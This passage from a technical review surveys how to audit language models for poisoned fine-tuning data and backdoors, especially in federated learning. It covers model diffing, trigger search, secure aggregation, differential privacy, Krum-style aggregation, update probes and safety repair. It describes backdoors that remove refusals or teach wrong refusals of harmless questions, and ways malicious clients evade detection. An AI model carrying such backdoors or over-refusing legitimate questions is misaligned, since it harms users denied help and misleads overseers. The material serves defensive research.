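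The researchers could recognise these clues because they had the list of beliefs. To an auditor without the list, "chocolate" suggests a topic to ask about but not what the model has learned about it. The method may be less informative about refusals. If the logit for "sorry" rises everywhere, the model has probably become more inclined to refuse, but the auditor still has to find out which requests it now declines and whether it should decline them.

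Diluting the training data also makes auditing harder. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) showed that training on a single narrow subject leaves readable traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. Mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning set weakens these traces. Diff Mining worked better than this earlier method at every mixture tested, up to two parts of unrelated text for each part of fine-tuning data. If refusals make up 5% of a fine-tuning set, there are 19 other samples for each refusal, a much greater dilution than any tested.

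Comparing internal features instead of outputs isn't clearly better. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that having a language model describe how the outputs differ worked about as well as a method based on internal features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that researchers can find it hard to tell whether a feature of the fine-tuned model comes from the fine-tuning. Developers already compare internal features, though. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Anthropic did so to follow how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise when someone was testing it.

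### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

A backdoor is hard to find because the model behaves normally until its trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in the input. An auditor who has the training data can look for unusual phrases that recur and test them on the model, while an auditor without the data has to search for the trigger without those leads.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that an auditor cannot find a backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do. Models contain many harmless patterns that work the same way. For example, the words "Respond Spanish:" make a model switch languages, and a search for every such pattern would produce mostly false alarms. They therefore gave their detectors the purpose of each backdoor, such as removing refusals, and tested only whether they could find the signal that triggers it. The best method recovered the signal 42% of the time.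 Two others never did, and instead found unrelated phrases that made the model comply with harmful requests.

Yet the poisoned models were easy to recognise as abnormal. Many unrelated words could also switch off their refusals, and their accuracy on a truthfulness test changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. An auditor could reject such a model without finding the signal. Hughes and colleagues expect a more careful attacker to avoid these side effects, so their models are probably easier to detect than the ones that matter most.

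Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, dispute the claim that the auditor must know what to look for. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the signal, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden part. The auditor then sends both models a wider range of prompts and scores each prompt x by

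score(x) = Σₗ [ 1 − cos( hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x) ) ]

where hₗ and h′ₗ are the activations of the suspect and the copy at layer l. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned. Prompts on subjects *close* to the signal also score high, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the exact words.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and measured the rankings on a scale where 1 is ideal. The ranking scored 0.78 for a backdoor that responds to obsessive Harry Potter fans, compared with 0.18 for a random order, and 0.40 for a well-known backdoor with a fixed signal, compared with 0.17. They also looked for political censorship in Qwen2.5, a case closer to the problem of wrong refusals. There, the cosine score reached 0.30 and a version that uses plain distance reached 0.54, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

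The pool of prompts makes these results look somewhat better than they are. A language model generated most of the prompts without any information about the backdoors, but Haselhorst and colleagues also asked for a few groups close to the signals, reasoning that any large collection would include some. A ranking also has a top entry even when the model is clean, so these figures don't give a false positive rate.

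The best available figures for detecting backdoors in trained models come from Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner, which tries to make a model repeat poisoned samples it has memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21%. The scanner also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained themselves.

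Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger in the model's parameters without running the model. The method ranked part of the trigger first in 12 of 14 models in one test and 10 of 12 in another. It failed on all 16 models from an attacker who had adapted to it.

In federated learning, the server operator has the global model from before and after each round, so methods that need only the two models still work. But without the clients' samples, the operator has much less information for deciding which questions to ask.

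## What the server can see in federated learning

How much the operator of a federated server can see beyond the global model depends on the protocol.

| What the operator sees | What the operator can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' samples | Individual samples and patterns across them, by reading, filters and dataset-level audits | Why a bad sample is there |
| Each client's update | Its size and direction, and how the model behaves with that update added | Whether the samples behind it are correct |
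| Only the sum of the updates | Whether a round changed the model for the worse | Which client was responsible |
| Only the sum with random noise added | The same, if the change is large compared with the noise | Which client was responsible, and small changes |
| Only the final model | Its behaviour and internals | Which round or client was responsible |

Al Mamun and colleagues' phrase "not directly observable" applies only to the first row. An operator who sees individual updates can still test them without seeing any records. For the clinic that declines every question about medication doses, for example, the operator can add the clinic's update to the global model, ask the resulting model 100 harmless questions about doses and count the refusals.

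An operator who has only the final model can find damage to its safety by sending it harmful requests, but can't tell which clients caused the damage. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated federated training of Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of public datasets. A safety classifier accepted 75.8% of the model's responses to harmful requests when every client was honest, but only 20.8% when 20% of the clients were malicious. The model's score on a general test of chat quality rose from 2.72 to 3.18, so an operator who tested only ordinary conversation would have noticed nothing wrong.

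### Why operators hide individual updates

An update can reveal the text that produced it. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) notes that inspecting a phone's latest update can sometimes reveal individual words its owner typed. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) cites several later papers on recovering private text from language model updates.

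An operator could therefore try to audit clients by reconstructing their samples, but a successful audit would give the operator the private text that federated learning is meant to keep on the device.

### Secure aggregation

In the secure aggregation protocol from Bonawitz and colleagues, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. The masks cancel when the server adds up the masked updates, so the server can recover only the sum of the original updates.

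Suppose three clients have updates of 3, 5 and 40. Clients 1 and 2 agree on a mask of 4, clients 1 and 3 on a mask of 1, and clients 2 and 3 also on a mask of 1.

| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | + 4 + 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | − 4 + 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | − 1 − 1 | 38 |
| Sum | 48 | 0 | 48 |

Masks this small hide very little, since 38 still stands out. In the real protocol, the masks range over all possible values and the arithmetic wraps around like a clock. If the numbers wrap at 100, each mask can be anything from 0 to 99. The same three messages could then come from a round in which client 1 had the update of 40 and client 3 had the update of 3, with masks of 60, 8 and 57:

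- Client 1: 40 + 60 + 8 = 108, which wraps to 8
- Client 2: 5 − 60 + 57 = 2
- Client 3: 3 − 8 − 57 = −62, which wraps to 38

Any three updates that add up to 48 could have produced these messages. For each such set of updates, exactly 100 of the million possible combinations of masks would produce them, so the messages are equally likely whichever set the clients sent. An operator can't tell from the messages which client was unusual, or whether any was, because three clients that each sent 16 would also give the average of 16.

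Phones often disconnect partway through a round, which leaves masks that don't cancel. Each client therefore gives the others shares of its secrets, and a large enough group of the remaining clients can supply what the server needs to remove the leftover masks. This recovery is slow. With 500 clients, the server in Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype needed 2 seconds when nobody dropped out and 143 seconds when 30% did. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes the recovery step as a major bottleneck when there are many users.

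The protocol keeps updates private but does not check them. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledge that a client could send double its real values and probably escape notice. If the sum is obviously malformed, they suggest running the round again with different clients. That works when bad clients are very rare. If 1% of clients are bad and each round has 100 clients, about 63% of rounds (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) will include at least one bad client.

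*SAFELearning* (2021) adds that the server may have no validation data with which to test the combined model. This matters less when testing refusals, because an operator can write the test prompts.

There is also a level of access between single updates and their sum. In the scheme that Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris (2026), in *INDEXGUARD*, propose, each client reveals which K adapter parameters changed most, but not by how much. The server measures how far two clients' lists overlap:

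overlap = number of parameters on both lists / K

It then excludes groups of clients whose lists are suspiciously similar and uses secure aggregation for the others. The lists still leak some information about the clients' data. The basic version also relies on clients to report their lists honestly, which a malicious client may not do.

### Clipping, noise and differential privacy

A server can limit each client's influence without examining its samples. Clipping shrinks any update that exceeds a maximum size S:

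clip(u) = u · min(1, S / ‖u‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of the update. With S set to 10, the updates 3, 5 and 40 become 3, 5 and 10, and their average falls from 16 to 6. The server has not determined whether the 40 was malicious.

Adding random noise can turn this limit into a formal guarantee called differential privacy. The guarantee compares two training runs that differ by one client. For any outcome, such as producing a model that fails a particular safety test,

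P(outcome in one run) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome in the other run) + δ

A small ε means that one client can hardly change the odds, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this guarantee as a defence against poisoning. If k clients are malicious, the factor e^ε grows to e^(kε).

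Suppose an honest training run has a 1% chance of producing a model that fails the test, and ε is 0.5. Ignoring δ, the guarantee gives these limits:

| Malicious clients | Factor | Highest possible chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 12 | 12% |
| 9 | 90 | 90% |
| 10 | 148 | No limit |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may fall well short of them. But in this example, an operator who expects ten malicious clients gets no guarantee.

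Making ε smaller requires more noise, which also damages the model. For a classifier, Xie and colleagues calculate how many malicious clients it can tolerate before its answer might change. With δ set to zero, their formula is

k < (1 / 2ε) · ln(p₁ / p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average confidence in the most likely and second most likely answers. If a classifier gives "refuse" 90% and "answer" 10%, it can tolerate 10 malicious clients at ε = 0.1 but only 1 at ε = 1. If the extra noise needed for ε = 0.1 reduces the split to 55% and 45%, the number falls back to 1. The team tested its guarantees on images and tweets, so how well they would work for a chat model's refusals is an open question.

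In practice, ε is often too large for this kind of guarantee to be useful. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) aimed for values below 10 and reached 6.23 in one experiment, with a guarantee that covered single training examples. At that value the factor e^ε is about 508, so the guarantee would allow a single example to raise the probability of an outcome from 1% to 100%. Clipping and noise may still help when the formal limit is useless, and Xie and colleagues cite several experiments in which these methods weakened backdoors.

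Clipping is also hard to combine with secure aggregation. Xie and colleagues assume that a trusted server clips each update, which requires seeing it. Under secure aggregation, the clients must clip their own updates, and a malicious client can skip that step. Bonawitz and colleagues considered making clients prove that their values were in range, but in 2017 even one such proof would have required more resources than the rest of the protocol.

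### Unusual clients with good data

Clipping depends on the size of an update, not on the quality of the data. A clinic for a rare disease may send large updates because the global model handles its patients' questions poorly. If the clinic's samples train the model to answer those questions, clipping reduces their influence, and the model may keep refusing to answer.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed the effect with handwritten digits. They cut the training examples of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and did not change the other digits.

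| Training | Accuracy on 8 | Accuracy on 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| With clipping and noise | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone lowered accuracy on the digit 8 only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining clipping with noise. The rare digit produced larger gradients at the start of training, so its gradients were more likely to exceed the clipping limit.

Their experiment with a federated language model, trained on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, gave less clear results. Clipping and noise lowered accuracy for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words, but made little difference for people with larger vocabularies. Accuracy rose for people with very small vocabularies, mainly because the researchers had replaced emojis and symbols with a single placeholder that was easy to predict.

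Experiments on other data gave results similar to those on digits. *Enforcing fairness in private federated learning* (2021) reports that clipping widened an accuracy gap between groups from 13% to almost 17% on a dataset of handwritten characters, and that adding noise widened it to more than 40%. *SoK* (2023) describes similar losses for small groups when models classify X-rays or predict patient deaths. The same mechanism would apply to refusals, though none of these experiments measured them.

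### Whether privacy rules out auditing

An operator can test what the model has learned by sending it new prompts, which doesn't require anyone's private data. The argument that privacy and auditing conflict is based on the difficulty of checking individual samples, since nobody can judge a refusal without reading the prompt and the response.

The argument also assumes that nobody but the client may read the samples. Federated learning requires only that the samples stay with the client, so the client's own staff can review them and report an error rate, though the operator then has to trust that report.

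The operator can learn about a client's training data by testing how the client's update changes the model's behaviour. When the operator adds the clinic's update to the global model and counts refusals, the operator learns that the clinic discourages answers about doses. This is sensitive, but far less so than the patients' messages. Inspecting the update itself is less useful, because reading it violates the clinic's privacy if it contains enough information to recover the text, and otherwise it can't show whether a refusal was right.

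Secure aggregation and noise remove most of the evidence about individual clients, but an operator can still measure a problem across all of them. Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, developed ways to estimate how much worse a federated model performs for some groups while protecting information about who belongs to them. They concluded that privacy need not conflict with finding such gaps, because the error in these estimates shrinks rapidly as more clients take part.

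A simpler method shows why numbers matter. Each client reports whether the model refused a particular harmless question, but reverses its answer with a probability of 25%. No single report can then be taken at face value. If the true refusal rate is r, the expected share of "yes" reports is

0.25 + 0.5 · r

If 30% of reports are "yes", the estimated refusal rate is 10%. The margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points with 100,000 clients and about 6 points with 1,000. With 10 clients it is 57 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

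Privacy is compatible with auditing a model and measuring how common a fault is, but it conflicts with tracing the fault to a client and deciding whether a particular sample is wrong.

### A few hospitals or millions of phones

Suppose five hospitals train a model together, each with 2,000 refusal samples. Their contract could require a clinician at each hospital to read 59 randomly chosen samples, which would take about an hour. If 5% of a hospital's samples were wrong, a clinician who recognised every error would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The contract could also require hospitals to keep their samples so that an outside auditor could examine them on site if the model later misbehaved.

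The data are then observable, though not by the server. But a hospital with something to hide could choose a lenient reader or replace the random selection with its best samples. Having an outside auditor draw the sample would reduce that risk, if privacy law allows the visit.

Secure aggregation offers less protection in such a small group. If there were only three hospitals, any two could work together to subtract their updates from the sum and recover the third's. Noise also distorts the average more. If the noise has a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit S, then after averaging its standard deviation is a fifth of the largest possible update with 5 clients, but a five-hundredth with 500.

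Xie and colleagues therefore consider protecting each record more suitable for institutions than protecting each client. That protects individual patients but does little to limit a bad hospital. If all 2,000 of its samples are wrong, k in the formula is 2,000 and the guarantee is meaningless.

The claim that client data are not observable is much stronger when the clients are millions of phones. The operator can't send a reviewer to each phone, and the owners have not agreed to let anyone read their messages. Different phones take part in each round, so even a client the operator has identified might not return. Volunteers could share their samples, but their messages may differ from everyone else's.

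Randomised reports from millions of phones give accurate statistics, so the operator of a phone network can measure a fault precisely without knowing where it came from. A hospital network can trace a fault but has too few participants for accurate private statistics.

### What operators of real systems can inspect

Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented recent case. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that Google has used to train the keyboard's models. In the older one, phones computed updates themselves, and secure aggregation and noise limited what the server could learn from those updates.

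In the new system, phones encrypt and upload the training data itself. Only programs on a published list can decrypt the data, and they run inside trusted hardware, which is designed to keep even the operator from seeing the data. Each phone checks the list before uploading. According to Daly and colleagues, the operator of a training job cannot access the raw data and sees only the results that the approved programs release.

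The samples are now on Google's servers, but the operator still can't see them. This could make auditing easier, because a program that can read the samples could also filter them before training. The operator would have to plan for this, since only programs on the list of those allowed to decrypt a phone's data when it is uploaded can decrypt it later. The filter could stay secret, because the system allows private processing of each user's data as long as the published program still guarantees privacy. An attacker then couldn't study the filter in advance.

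Google already uses a similar arrangement to study how people use generative AI. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, in which a language model inside trusted hardware reads each upload and turns it into structured data, such as a category. Analysts see only totals with noise added. An operator could use the same approach to estimate how often an assistant declines harmless requests, without anyone reading the conversations.

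The system has limits that matter for an audit. Its privacy guarantee applies to each upload separately, not to all of a person's uploads combined. It also can't stop fake clients from submitting invented records, and details such as the timing of a computation may still leak information.

Less public information is available about other deployments. Daly and colleagues mention Apple's federated training for its keyboard and Siri, and systems for hospital medical records and bank fraud detection, but do not describe what the operators of these systems can inspect. The Gboard models support typing features and do not decide which requests to refuse, so the evidence on federated refusal training still comes from simulations like Tao and colleagues'.

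## Detecting bad data from client updates and repairing the model

An operator who receives each client's update separately, without secure aggregation, can try to work out which clients trained on bad data. The operator has to infer the samples from the parameter changes they caused.

### From a parameter change to its cause

Local training adds up the effects of many samples. With plain gradient descent, a client's update is

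u = −η · Σₜ gₜ

where η is the learning rate and gₜ is the average gradient of the samples used at step t. Different datasets can lead to the same sum. In a model with one parameter, ten samples that each move it by 0.1 and two samples that each move it by 0.5 both produce an update of 1. A real adapter has millions of parameters, so its update contains far more information, but the operator has to know what pattern bad data would leave there.

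Unless the operator reconstructs the client's private text, the conclusion can only be a probability. Bayes' rule gives it as

odds of bad data after seeing u = odds before × P(u | bad data) / P(u | good data)

Suppose 80% of clients with bad data send a certain kind of update, and so do 2% of clients with good data, a ratio of 40. If 20% of all clients have bad data, a client that sends such an update has a 91% chance of having bad data. If only 1% of all clients have bad data, the chance is 29%.

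Honest clients with unusual data, such as a rare-disease clinic, lower the ratio. If 10% of honest clients send the suspicious kind of update, the ratio falls from 40 to 8, and the 29% falls to about 7%.

### Krum and the honest outlier

Robust aggregation tries to limit the damage without knowing what bad data look like. A well-known rule is Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017. It gives each update a score,

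score(i) = Σⱼ ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²

where the sum covers only the n − f − 2 updates closest to uᵢ. Here n is the number of updates and f is the number of malicious clients that the operator wants to guard against. Krum takes the update with the lowest score and ignores the rest. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

In this invented round, six clients each send an update to one parameter. The operator allows for one malicious client, so each score uses the 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 nearest updates.

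| Client | Update | Squared distances to the nearest three | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 + 1 + 4 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2 |
| D (malicious) | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 1 + 4 + 4 | 9 |
| F (rare-disease clinic) | 9 | 25 + 36 + 49 | 110 |

If Multi-Krum drops the update with the highest score, it drops the clinic's update and keeps the malicious client's. The average falls from 3.5 to 2.4, so the model learns much less about rare diseases.

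Other rules have a similar effect. Taking the median of each parameter gives 2.5 here. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values, gives 2.75. Both protect the model from a single extreme update, whether it comes from an attacker or a clinic with rare patients.

All these rules work best when bad updates are far from good ones, but updates from unsafe training data often aren't. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B with seven honest clients and three that held unsafe answers to harmful requests. They point out that learning to give detailed answers to harmful requests is much like learning to give them to ordinary requests, so the updates are similar.

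Across four combinations of datasets, the malicious clients caused the share of responses that a safety classifier accepted to fall by 31 to 55 percentage points. The researchers tried six existing defences, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, but the best one in each combination recovered only 1.7 to 5.4 points. In another test, with honest clients drawn from three datasets, Krum gave two of them no weight.

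A cruder safety test, which searches responses for typical refusal phrases, gave less consistent results. A defence called DnC improved the score by 20.6 points when 20% of clients were malicious, but worsened it by 6.9 points when 10% were. According to the paper's abstract, the gain from existing defences is at most 4 points, but its tables show larger gains.

The main experiments also put the older methods at a disadvantage, because only three of the ten clients took part in each round. With three malicious clients among the ten, about 18% of rounds would have a malicious majority, and no rule that trusts the majority can work in those rounds. Krum's guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 updates to tolerate f malicious clients, so it needs at least five updates to tolerate one. With three updates and f = 1, its formula has no neighbours to sum over. These results are therefore good evidence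 about small rounds, but weaker evidence about Krum in rounds with hundreds of clients.

### When honest clients work on different subjects

In *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by having all 15 clients take part in every round. Three clients were malicious. The other twelve all held medical exam questions, all held mathematics problems, or were split evenly between the two. The table shows how often the resulting model, based on Phi-3.5-Mini, gave a harmful answer to requests from the AdvBench benchmark. The original model did so 1.3% of the time.

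| Aggregation rule | All honest clients medical | All honest clients mathematics | Six of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| Geometric median | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

DnC and ClippedClustering both stopped the attack completely when all the honest clients had medical data, so an update can contain enough information to identify unsafe training. Both failed when half the honest clients had mathematics data instead.

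The way the two methods work suggests a reason. DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes those that lie farthest along it. ClippedClustering limits the size of each update, groups updates by direction and keeps the largest group. When some honest clients train on medicine and others on mathematics, the biggest difference between updates may well come from the subject. The experiment did not confirm this explanation, which also doesn't account for DnC's failure when every honest client had mathematics problems. In that case DnC did worse than a plain average, perhaps because it removed honest clients.

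Clients train together to learn from data they don't have themselves, so a federation whose clients all have the same kind of data has less reason to exist. The mixed column is therefore more realistic, although an even split between two subjects is still a simple kind of variety.

Wrong refusals raise the same difficulty. Al Mamun and colleagues, in their August 2025 paper, found four update-based defences ineffective against wrongly taught refusals.

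### Similar updates as a warning sign

Krum treats an update as suspicious if it is far from the others. Other methods look for clients whose updates are too alike, on the assumption that attackers with a common goal will send more similar updates than honest clients do. These methods often compare updates by cosine similarity, which ignores size, so the updates (1, 2) and (10, 20) count as identical.

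Ye and colleagues found that the direction of client updates alone did not reveal unsafe data. They trained ten clients on five datasets, three honest and two unsafe, with two clients per dataset. They compared every pair of updates by cosine similarity at round 100, and the malicious clients did not form a group. FoolsGold, a method that reduces the weight of clients with similar updates, still gave the malicious clients some weight.

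Backdoors seem to leave a clearer pattern. Dogani and colleagues tested their IndexGuard method, which compares lists of the most-changed adapter parameters, with 30 clients, six of them malicious. It separated malicious from honest clients perfectly on two instruction datasets with backdoors that produce toxic responses, and its AUROC was at least 0.982 on news and film-review classification. When the data was more uneven among the honest clients, accuracy in classifying clients fell only slightly, from 99.1% to 97.2% for the backdoor that was hardest to detect.

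In the main tests, all the malicious clients used the same kind of backdoor, which is when a backdoor spreads fastest. Detection was much weaker when malicious clients misreported their lists, with an AUROC as low as 0.55. Excluding clients also loses whatever good data they have. On the news task, accuracy on ordinary inputs was 65.1% with IndexGuard and 69.0% without it.

These results apply only partly to safety data. The toxic backdoors are relevant, but the researchers did not test clients whose data contained openly unsafe answers or wrong refusals. IndexGuard flags small groups of clients whose lists overlap unusually closely, so it might flag five clinics that follow the same guideline on medication doses. Dogani and colleagues acknowledge that the method may exclude honest clients when their data differ greatly from other clients' data.

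### A probe trained on labelled updates

Two client updates can point in almost the same direction and still differ in a way that matters. For example, the cosine similarity of (10, 10, 1) and (10, 10, −1) is 199/201, or about 0.99, so a method that compares only direction would treat them as nearly identical. A classifier that uses only the third number can tell them apart. The operator has to know which numbers to use, and can learn this from labelled examples.

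Tao and colleagues took this approach in Safe-FedLLM, which they presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. Their detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads numbers from inside a model. It takes the changes to the B matrices in the model's first layer, puts them in one long list x, scales the list to length 1 and computes

s = σ(a · x + c)

where training sets the weights a and the constant c. The result is an estimated probability that the update is malicious, and the probe flags an update if s is at least 0.8. Because of the scaling, doubling an update does not change its score.

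To train the probe, the researchers simulated a federation in which half the clients were malicious and recorded updates from the first ten rounds. The honest clients had real chatbot conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat and WildChat, while the malicious clients had unsafe answers from either BeaverTails or MaliciousGen, a machine-written set. The later tests used different samples from the same four sources.

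The probe's scores determine how far the server trusts each client. There are three versions:

- The step-level version checks the client's adapter after each of ten local training steps. The trust value is the share of checks that the client has passed, and older checks count for less.
- The client-level version checks only the final update in each round and averages the results over the rounds in which the client took part.
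- The shadow-level version has the client train a second adapter, which the server uses only for checking. If a share ρ of the steps looks malicious, the trust value is (1 − ρ)⁷.

In the shadow-level version, one suspicious step in ten reduces trust to 0.48, and five in ten reduce it to 0.008. The server multiplies each client's sample count by its trust value before averaging. If three clients have equal sample counts and two are fully trusted while the third has a trust of 0.008, the third gets 0.4% of the weight instead of 33%. If average trust in a round falls below 0.2, the server skips the round.

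Tao and colleagues tested federations of ten clients with 500 samples each. Training ran for 100 rounds, with three clients taking part in each round. The table shows the share of responses to harmful requests that a safety classifier classified as safe when 30% of clients were malicious and trained on BeaverTails data.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat |
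|---|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 75.8% | 53.9% | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| Plain average | 14.8% | 7.9% | 44.2% | 37.7% |
| Best of seven older defences | 20.6% | 7.7% | 67.1% | 64.6% |
| Step-level | 76.4% | 52.5% | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| Client-level | 66.0% | 54.8% | 56.7% | 75.8% |
| Shadow-level | 77.1% | 51.4% | 96.9% | 96.0% |

In all four cases, the shadow-level version restored safety to roughly the level of a federation with no malicious clients. The other two versions did well on Llama, but on Qwen with LMSYS-Chat, four of the older defences outperformed both. The three-client rounds again put the older defences at a disadvantage, though the probe was tested on the same rounds.

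The researchers also varied the share of malicious clients from 20% to 50%. With Llama and LMSYS-Chat, the shadow-level version stayed between 75.0% and 77.3%. With WildChat, it ranged from 41.5% to 51.4% and was lowest when half the clients were malicious.

All three versions caught at least 97% of the malicious updates on Llama. Their false positive rates differed more, at 4.8% to 18.3% for the step-level version, 2.5% to 17.2% for the client-level version, and 0% to 0.6% for the shadow-level version. The client-level percentages are consistent with only 60 checks in each setting, of which 29 to 46 were of honest clients. Even with no false alarms in 46 checks, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The uncertainty is larger because those checks repeatedly covered the same eight honest clients.

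When 20% of clients were malicious and the honest data came from LMSYS-Chat, the client-level version wrongly flagged 13% of honest updates, and 70% of the updates it flagged were malicious. If only 1% of clients were malicious, then at the same error rates only about 7% of flagged updates would be malicious.

The extra computation raised training time only from 2 hours 35 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. The shadow-level version doubled memory use from 20.6 GB to 41.2 GB, which a hospital could provide but a phone could not. Chat quality mostly held up. The one clear exception was the step-level version on Llama with WildChat, which scored 3.02, compared with 3.95 for a plain average and 4.10 for the shadow-level version.

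Tao and colleagues list three limits. Every client must start from the same random adapter values that were used to train the probe. A probe trained for one base model may not work for another. The probe also becomes less reliable as the global model changes, which is why the step-level and client-level versions stop updating their trust values after round 20.

The tests leave out several cases that matter for auditing safety data. All the malicious clients had unsafe answers, so the results don't show whether a probe can detect wrong refusals. An operator would presumably have to train it on examples of them. The researchers also don't report testing the probe on unsafe data from a source missing from its training. In each test, all the honest clients drew on one collection of general chat, so none resembled the rare-disease clinic. A probe might handle that clinic better than Krum does,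 because it checks for signs of unsafe training rather than distance from the majority, but it might also misclassify an unfamiliar subject as an attack.

The shadow-level version also requires clients to train the second adapter as instructed, which the server can't confirm from the numbers they send.

### Repairing the combined model

An operator can also leave the culprits unidentified and repair the combined model. Ye and colleagues did this after the last round, using data that the server made for itself:

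1. A language model writes a set of harmful requests and a set of ordinary ones.
2. The same model answers them. For each harmful request, the prompt adds a reminder that the question is dangerous and asks for a safe response. The model answers the ordinary requests directly.
3. The server fine-tunes the combined adapter on 1,000 of these samples for 500 steps.

The harmful requests train the model to respond safely, and the ordinary ones help it stay useful. The researchers compared repair data from an existing dataset, an outside model, and the damaged model itself. The table again gives the share of responses to harmful requests that a safety classifier accepted, with the honest clients' data named first.

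| Model | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, MaliciousGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 66.2% | 66.2% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| Three of ten malicious, no repair | 26.0% | 11.4% | 12.3% | 5.8% |
| Repaired with an existing dataset | 44.2% | 34.3% | 17.5% | 13.3% |
| Repaired with an outside model's data | 84.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 72.5% |
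| Repaired with the damaged model's own data | 72.9% | 72.7% | 57.7% | 62.1% |

Repairing the model with data from an outside model left it safer than training with only honest clients would have. This is partly because the model started as a version of Llama-2 without safety training, so the repair also taught it things that an ordinary assistant would already know. Data from the damaged model itself worked less well but was still better than honest training alone, presumably because the model could still recognise a dangerous question when the prompt pointed out the danger.

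The loss of helpfulness was small. The largest drop on a chat benchmark scored out of 10 was 0.41 points, for one of the models repaired with its own data. In a separate test where honest clients also had programming data, the attacked model solved 14.6% of coding problems and the repaired model solved 17.7%. With 50 and 100 clients, the method also raised acceptance from around 10% to above 80%.

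An operator can apply the repair without knowing whether an attack took place. When Ye and colleagues applied it to a model trained only by honest clients with WildChat data, acceptance rose from 43.3% to 74.6%. It would therefore make sense to run the repair routinely before releasing a federated model.

The repair also gives the operator safety data that people can read. One person could check all 1,000 samples, and the operator could run filters and dataset-level audits on them without violating anyone's privacy. If the outside model wrote poor refusals, a reviewer could find and correct them before the server used them.

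The researchers measured the repaired model's safety on harmful requests and its general chat quality, but not how often it refused harmless questions, which is the main gap in the evidence. Bianchi and colleagues saw over-refusal with 2,000 safety samples, so a repair with 1,000 could plausibly cause some too.

The same procedure might undo wrong refusals if the server trained on harmless questions with helpful answers, but those questions would have to cover the topics the model wrongly refuses. For the clinic that declines all questions about medication doses, a general set of everyday requests might include none about doses, so the model could go on refusing them. An operator would first have to discover the fault by testing the model. A hidden backdoor is harder to repair because the operator doesn't know the signal that triggers it, and Hu and colleagues found that some backdoors survive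 later safety training on clean data.

Repair also leaves the bad client in the federation. If training resumes from the repaired model, the same client can damage it again, so the operator has to repeat the repair before each release or combine it with a method that identifies bad clients.

### The cost in task accuracy

Li and colleagues reported a less favourable result in 2024. They took three assistants that already had safety training and fine-tuned them on medical exam questions. Three malicious clients took part at the start, and within five rounds the rate of harmful answers rose to as much as 57% on one benchmark and 65% on another. The rate stayed high after those clients left, even though nine honest clients continued training. In the last few rounds, only clients with safety conversations took part, and the rate dropped below 10%.

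The paper describes the loss of accuracy on the target task as dramatic, but its detailed figures are more mixed. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the medical questions fell by up to 3%, which a federation of hospitals might accept. Accuracy on mathematics, which the model was not training on, fell by 20%. This suggests that realignment can damage abilities that the operator isn't testing.

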